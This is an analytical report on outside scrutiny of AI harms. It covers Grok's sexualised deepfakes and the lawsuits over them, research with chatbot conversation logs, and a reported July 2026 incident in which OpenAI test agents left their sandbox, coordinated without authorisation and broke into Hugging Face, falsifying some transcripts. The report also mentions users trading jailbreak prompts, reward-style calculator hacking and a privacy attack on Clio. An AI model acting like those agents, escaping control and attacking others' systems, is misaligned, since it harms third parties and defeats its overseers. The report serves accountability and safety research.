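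Reviewers also have to guess the age of people in altered or invented pictures. If they mistook one in 500 of the sexualised adults for a child, they would add about 6,000 images to the estimate for children. They could also miss children who look older. Tom's Guide rightly points out in *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* that these figures are estimates, not a confirmed count of illegal images. Later accounts tend to omit that qualification. For example, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

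The company could probably make a more accurate estimate than any of these. In November 2026 it said that it automatically screens every prompt and every image the tool produces (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). If it already did so in January, it had the records for a nearly complete count.

Outsiders, by contrast, depended on what X left visible. X removed the media tab from Grok's profile after the flood of undressing requests, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. A month earlier, the Commission had fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. Grok's separate app and website had no public feed. Working with the magazine Wired, AI Forensics found that Grok would produce images there that were far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts, but nobody outside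 the company could say how many. Counting them would have required access to private conversations, which few outsiders have.

### Testing the repair

On 14 January, X announced that it had prevented the abuse for all users. This was easy to check because a single successful attempt would disprove it, whereas disproving a claim that abuse had become rarer would take a large sample.

CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* describes a test on 26 January in which reporters asked Grok to edit a photograph of a colleague, who had agreed to the test, to show them in a transparent bikini. The reporters used a device in Britain, then a connection that made them appear to be in Belgium and the United States. Grok made the edit each time, both in its free app and in the version for verified users on X, while saying that it did not know who was in the photograph.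 The automatic message "Legacy media lies" seems to have been the company's only reply to CBS News.

X's promise named only the Grok account on X, so the result in the app did not contradict it. X could also argue that the tool the reporters used on its site was not the account that replies in public. According to NDTV, Reuters found in early February that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users warned that those people had not consented.

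These tests are consistent with the fall that AI Forensics measured if the restrictions stopped most requests but not all, or if people moved to the app. The reporters showed what a determined user could still get, while AI Forensics sampled what users were mostly getting in public. AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, so the fall does not show that the measures announced on 14 January worked. The limit to paying users may have caused much of the drop, unless X had switched on the new measures before announcing them.

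Ofcom later reported that xAI had also restricted the app in January, after the regulator raised the matter, so that people could not make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. CBS News's test on a British device suggests that this restriction either came after 26 January or did not fully work.

Journalists could test whether Grok would make bikini pictures by using photos of consenting adults, but nobody could properly run the most important test, which was to ask for sexual images of a child and see whether the model refused. Outsiders had to look for images that other people had already made. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who seemed to be minors, and it reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation with official status under EU law for flagging illegal content.

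### Users who wanted the flaw

In the earlier cases, people who recognised a flaw usually had a reason to complain. A man who asks Grok to undress a colleague and receives the picture has what he wanted, and would probably give it a thumbs-up. A company that measured success by use would count the feature as a success. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) relays the claim that Grok's user base grew rapidly in December 2025 as people discovered how easily they could make such images.

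The discovery spread much as the one about Twitter's cropping had, but the examples people shared also taught others how to repeat the abuse. Virginia alleges that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a model's limits, and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. A developer that reads such exchanges can also learn from them.

Complaining therefore fell largely to the people in the pictures and to bystanders. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* stresses that users worked from ordinary photos posted online. A woman in one of those photos may never have used Grok, in which case even a perfect survey of its users would miss her, and she would have no conversation to attach to a report and no answer to rate. She may learn of the edited picture only when someone sends it to her.

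People who spoke up also risked retaliation. British MP Jess Asato said that after she criticised Musk and Grok, users made sexualised images of her, including a video in which she appeared to be drugged for a sexual assault, according to SUD.UA's *Elon Musk dragged to court over Grok*. In California, a group of women suing xAI asked to remain anonymous. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a judge refused to make them reveal their names and found their fear of retaliation reasonable.

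The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service barred her from suing in New York. On 20 October 2026, a Texas judge allowed the company's suit to continue, according to *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026).

### Who is responsible

xAI holds that responsibility lies with the people who make the requests. X said in January that anyone who used Grok to create unlawful images would face consequences. In its November statement, the company said that such people had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that they should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law. It said it had moved quickly to strengthen its protections and kept adjusting them as users changed tactics. It has also gone to court itself. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for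 generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported its suit in July against a man accused of making such images of adults and children, and by November it was suing at least two people.

The repeat tests fit badly with the claim that users worked around Grok's safeguards, because the testers told Grok that the person in the photograph objected instead of trying to trick it. A person who asks for a sexual picture of a child is still plainly to blame, and no filter stops everybody.

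Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the weakness was deliberate. According to the state, most major developers block sexualised images, but xAI marketed a "spicy mode" and gave Grok written instructions to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. If Virginia is right, better reporting by users would have achieved little, because the company had already chosen the behaviour they were reporting. No court has ruled on these allegations.

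Virginia and Oregon were the first American states to sue, in November 2026. Both relied on consumer protection law, which only partly fits the victims' situation. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" had been misled about its safety, but many people in the pictures may have no account. More than a dozen private suits had been filed by then, and these deal more directly with the harm to victims. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in September a judge refused to pause the California women's proposed class action or move it to Texas. Asato wants the High Court in London to order permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making sexualised images of her. The company replies that obviously fictitious content cannot breach anyone's privacy.

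Minnesota has put the duty on companies with a law that bans AI tools from turning a real person's picture into a sexual one and sets penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that the law violated free speech. In September a judge declined to suspend it while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

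The regulators have been slower. In October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law, but it had not yet issued even a provisional view. The Commission's case was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the Commission mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". In Paris, Musk missed a summons in April, and in May the prosecutor passed the inquiry to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

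Ofcom and the Commission were both investigating X, but neither could extend its case to the creation of images in Grok's separate app, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit ones. Ofcom attributes this to gaps in how the British law covers chatbots, and a Commission spokesperson said in January that the EU law applied only to designated platforms. Ofcom nevertheless persuaded the company to block pornographic images in the app for people in Britain. A new EU ban, which took effect in December 2026, targets the tools themselves, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, so it should also cover the app.

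## Conversation logs: who can study how models behave in use

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures on X because Grok posted them in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, and the developer keeps the records, known as logs. Anyone else studying how a model behaves with people in ordinary use can examine the few conversations that users have agreed to make public, or rely on what the company reports about the rest.

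### Two public collections

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations, through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement about their data and then confirm that the researchers could publish the data. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected conversations from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena. People could also use that website to talk to a single model.

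| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B, a small open one, in about half the conversations |
| Consent | An agreement and a second confirmation | The site's terms of use |

Neither collection is a fair sample of chatbot users. WildChat probably overrepresents the technical people who use Hugging Face and the Reddit users who shared links to it. Its anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make from a named account. Two automatic filters together flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and most of those OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. A few people can also account for many conversations. One prompt for getting around the model's limits appeared 3,903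 times but came from only 211 users.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues found that the dataset also contains groups of near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted. A failure rate measured in either collection could therefore differ greatly from the rate among ChatGPT's users.

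These collections let others check a study's results. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing those tagged as adversarial or explicit. Anyone who doubts its findings can read the same conversations.

Publishing conversation logs puts users' privacy at risk. Software removed names, phone numbers and email addresses from WildChat, but no such program catches every revealing detail. Zhao and colleagues also published each user's country and state, some browser details and a scrambled version of the internet address. They argue that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to a person, but acknowledge that these details could link several conversations by the same user. A question about a rare illness may not identify someone on its own, but it might when combined with their questions about a village school and an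 unusual job. Users also cannot withdraw a conversation once others have downloaded it.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no scrambled addresses, which protects its users better but prevents researchers from following anyone over time. Even WildChat rarely allows this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be published, then repeated the analysis on a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. After filtering, the WildChat data had about 1.4 conversations per address. The analysis stops at August 2024 because later data contained huge spikes in traffic. Researchers can therefore learn little from the public collections about harm that develops over weeks.

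### How Clio summarises conversations

Company studies cover far more people. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic analysed a million Claude conversations without having staff read them. Suppose a tenant asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about mould. Clio works in five steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and notes its main features, such as "help with a complaint to a landlord". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
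2. Another model turns that description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It assigns each description to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
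4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings and on a map, where staff can see, for example, how often Claude refused each kind of request.

On 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

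Anthropic loosens the privacy rules for safety investigations by dropping the minimum group size and the final check, and it can link results to accounts. A few authorised employees may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. In one such investigation, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also found through Clio that its safety filters had misclassified combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful content.

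Clio is poor at finding rare flaws. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. If the minimum group size were 50, staff would not see those ten conversations even if Clio put them all in the same group. Clio would probably separate them, because it usually groups conversations by what the user wanted, and the same kind of false claim could turn up in conversations about mould, tax and football. An analyst could ask Clio to describe the model's errors instead, but would first have to suspect them.

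### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

OpenAI used a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed identifying details, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. None of the researchers read the messages. To compare users' jobs and education, they sent approved queries to a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people.

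Anthropic and OpenAI published many of their instructions to the models, so outsiders can copy the methods but not apply them to the same conversations. OpenAI released 100,000 labelled WildChat messages with its study instead of the ChatGPT conversations. Other researchers can use these messages to check how well the labelling works on WildChat, but not whether the figures for ChatGPT are right.

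Estimates of how much people use chatbots for programming vary widely. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while an Anthropic study had reported 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two companies' users and to Anthropic's focus on work. Differences in how the studies labelled conversations may also contribute. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as coding, whereas Tamkin and colleagues put coding at 15–25% in every collection they compared, including WildChat. Anyone can examine the WildChat conversations to find out why the estimates differ, but only the companies can do this for Claude and ChatGPT.

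The ChatGPT study also left out people who gave their age as under 18, users who were not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions protect privacy, but they may remove some of the conversations that matter most for safety. Small percentages can also mislead, since the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection would be about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025.

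### Old conversations as tests for new models

Developers also use logs to test models before release. In OpenAI's simulated deployment, a new model responds to recent conversations that users had with earlier models. An automated search looks through the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counts the known kinds. After release, the same language model counts the known kinds again in real conversations. The method is useful evidence because OpenAI compared its forecasts with what happened. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

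For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had changed the method once after the model's release. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts. In the 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by half or more, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times and the older prompts seven times. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because OpenAI had chosen the older prompts from conversations in which earlier models had failed.

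The simulation seems better at finding a new flaw than at estimating how common it will be. Williams and colleagues tried it retrospectively on GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. However, it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would show the same behavior.

Anthropic has also used logs to create tests. Real usage patterns helped generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of Claude Mythos Preview's preferences, according to *Clio*, an entry in an online index to the model's system card.

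In this arrangement, users supply the situations, often without knowing it, and specialists decide what counts as misbehaviour and what to do about it. A replay is safer for users than an A/B test because users never see the new model's answer. But OpenAI's method replaces only one answer per conversation, so it cannot measure how a person and a model influence each other over weeks.

Conversations in which a model edits files or uses online services are harder to replay, because the files and services will have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate these tools, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. They asked GPT-5.4 to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the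 old code, past tool results and read-only versions of the services.

### Replaying WildChat

Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, instead of private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), by Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI, compared forecasts made this way with the company's private data. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but replaying WildChat is much less useful for comparing two models. In Williams and colleagues' tests, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

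The forecasts' errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about tool use. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from 2023 and 2024.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. They used an OpenAI model to judge the answers and admit that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed with a second judge, but that was also an OpenAI model. Outsiders could repeat the ranking with a judge from another company, but not the accuracy check, because only the developer knows how often its model failed after release.

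### Dangerous requests and specialist judgment

Logs can also alert specialists to individual conversations. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into requests to ChatGPT for help with poisons and biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Hundreds of users had asked for such help since the previous summer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some of them received step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought even high-school biology students could follow.

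OpenAI said these conversations were real attempts to obtain harmful information, not its own tests, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Scientists and bioterrorism specialists then examined the conversations, and the company blocked the users.

Specialists were needed to judge whether the answers would work, as with the nerve agent that GPT-4 suggested to a tester. But a review of flagged conversations cannot show how many dangerous answers went unflagged. To estimate that number, specialists would also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations about biology, most of them presumably innocent questions from students and researchers.

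The newspaper's account also raises doubts about what OpenAI did with its findings. The Decoder relays that the company rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. OpenAI replied that it designs its systems to reject harmful requests, tests every new version and gives offenders' details to the police when there is a real danger.

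Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without reading the conversations, which would be dangerous to publish. An independent reviewer with confidential access could examine the answers and the decision to lower the rating.

### Donated conversations and vetted access

WildChat is already a form of data donation, and it has been useful even to the companies with the largest private logs. But its GPT-4 service closed from July to October 2023 for lack of money, which shows how fragile such projects can be. Researchers could instead ask people to donate their existing chat histories, which might include long conversations by ordinary users. Donors would still select themselves, though, and people ashamed of a conversation might be the least willing to share it. Donors also cannot consent for a sister or colleague whose troubles they describe.

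Company studies include more people partly because they require less explicit consent. OpenAI excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, so people who never looked at that setting could be included. Facebook relied on a similarly broad data policy for its experiment on users' emotions, although that experiment changed what users saw, while OpenAI's study only counted old messages.

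Vetted access lets selected outsiders study private logs. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three institutions design their own studies using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists them as research groups at Stanford and Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that each had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic published the summaries and believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

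The pilot let outsiders choose the questions, which is an improvement on reading a company's report. But Anthropic chose the outsiders, who saw only what its tool produced. Another group that doubted their results would need Anthropic's permission to draw a new sample.

Wider access also creates new privacy risks. Anthropic commissioned an audit of the pilot, and the auditors could not identify any users. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports successful attacks on a local copy of Clio, which processed invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could plant conversations in the data extracted the person's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

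The attack worked less often on larger collections, and the researchers did not try it on Anthropic's live system. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters. Annamalai and colleagues instead want formal guarantees that mathematically limit how much one person's data can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to detailed written summaries.

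A legal right of access would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill. EU law already gives them some rights to data from the largest online platforms, but the European Commission fined X partly for restricting that access, which suggests that companies will not always comply willingly.

Sheahan and Carroll propose a more modest step that doesn't require giving outsiders access to private logs. Companies could test newer public collections against their own records and publish how far off the forecasts were. Researchers would have to trust the company's figures, but they would know how much to rely on their own tests.

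## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a failure users could not see

Logs of customers' conversations don't record failures that happen elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own with software tools, and were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

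No ChatGPT user could have encountered this flaw. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that a research model it had never intended to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, was also involved, but without some of the public version's safeguards. The attack did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data, so users had nothing unusual to report.

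### Who noticed

Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to help separate serious security alerts from routine ones. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they used. Staff at OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
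|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found signs of a serious break-in to an internal system and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
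| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI pointed to the hacking tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's inquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July shows how little the company knew. Its agents had finished the attack four days earlier, and it was asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

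OpenAI's staff had encountered the problem more than six weeks before the attack and partly recognised it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Employees' early doubts about GPT-4o may have been overlooked in a similar way. More alerts would probably not have helped while staff treated each one as a separate technical fault.

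Even the discovery on 20 July was partly due to chance. The previous day's alert concerned other activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While following it up, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI soon.

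### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

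The 700 agents that became attackers were at most a few per cent of those under test, not more than half, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. But most of the others may never have seen the messages, so this percentage does not show how many would have refused to join.

The investigators received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

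OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen that way come mostly from attackers, so they are of little use for estimating how many agents saw the messages and did not take part. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

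METR checked this set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in it for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if all 100 had matched, up to 3% of the messages could still have come from agents missing from the set.

The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented METR from repeating the test with one condition changed, as Twitter's researchers had done to find out what influenced the photo crop.

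OpenAI also limited the period that the investigation covered. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran from 7 to 13 July, while METR says that the agreed period began on 26 June but that nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Within those dates, METR had seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced such behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

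The account of the missed alerts, the most embarrassing part for OpenAI, therefore comes mainly from the company itself. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but METR had no mandate to confirm them and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The alerts OpenAI lists are believable, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but it is harder to know whether the list is complete.

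The amount of text was another obstacle. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, with a token being about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

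Sol was an uncomfortable choice of assistant for reading the transcripts. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, though that model might have shared some of the same faults. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

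Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the text. METR also says it worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the worry, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

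Despite these limits, the investigators reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's about why the models broke in. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that the models had done so to obtain solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more securely would not have removed that reason for breaking in.

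### Why the public cannot do this work

Some of the most serious risks arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour, so it has an interest in earlier access, but the argument is sound. It applies even more strongly to public evaluation, which usually starts after the final version is finished.

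Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. On 27 June, the important decision was whether to stop the test. Chatbot Arena voters and DEF CON contestants can judge a model's answers, but they can't see how an on-call engineer handles an alert.

Some tests also require access that a company cannot safely give everyone. OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, so that it can measure the most a model can do. If it let any customer do the same, it would also give them the hacking capability that the tests measure.

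But filters can also hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI's filters also hindered METR until OpenAI gave it a version of Sol without them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Developers decide who gets such exemptions, and therefore who can use their models to investigate.

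Other risks are hard for the public to study even after release, because the developer withholds the capability. OpenAI limits the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, for example. A customer who asks for help with an attack and gets a refusal learns only that the block worked that time. Even many refusals would not show how dangerous Astra could be if the block failed, or if OpenAI's own staff ran it without one.

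### Evaluators inside the companies

If only experts can do this work, someone has to check the experts, especially those who work for the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

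The accord is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic had its own reason to act, since Claude models had also got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. METR was investigating those incidents by early October.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything itself because some details would help attackers or are commercially sensitive. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

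OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of them.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
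| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

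This is much closer than most outside testing, but employees can see more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

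Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. So an engineer outside the approved group who thought the June test should have stopped could not tell Apollo in confidence. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute may give other employees a further reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

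The rules on publication are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore at least learn where information is missing.

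Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, approves of the four assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

METR's summer investigation supports the case for close access. METR understood the incident much better after each extra visit, because it could question the researchers who had built the data sets and ask for what was missing. But access alone would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own employees, who had more access than any assessor, saw the alerts in June and July. An embedded evaluator would have made a difference only by recognising the danger and persuading someone to keep the tests switched off. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if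 their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

### Money, independence and the law

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and being paid by the company adds another. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it could still lose business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

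Anthropic has also discussed trials in which non-profits would use their own funding. That would remove the payment but limit the work to what donors will support, and donors have interests too. The METR investigation shows that a non-profit may still need expensive help from the company, since METR could hardly have routinely bought $400,000 of computing for six days' work. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled how to fund evaluators or how they should report.

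Goodfire differs because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's research may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps debug a model is not well placed to give the public an independent assessment of it.

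The companies can back out of the pledges and the accord. OpenAI's signed agreements are firmer, but they cover short projects, and a company can decline to renew them. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's register of AI auditors helps identify the auditors, but does not by itself require a company to open its records to them.

A yearly audit would also be too slow to catch an incident like this one, where the attack came only two weeks after the alert of 27 June. But it could check whether the company had a rule for stopping a test after such an alert and whether staff had followed it. The audit's value would then depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on how much of the result the public can read.

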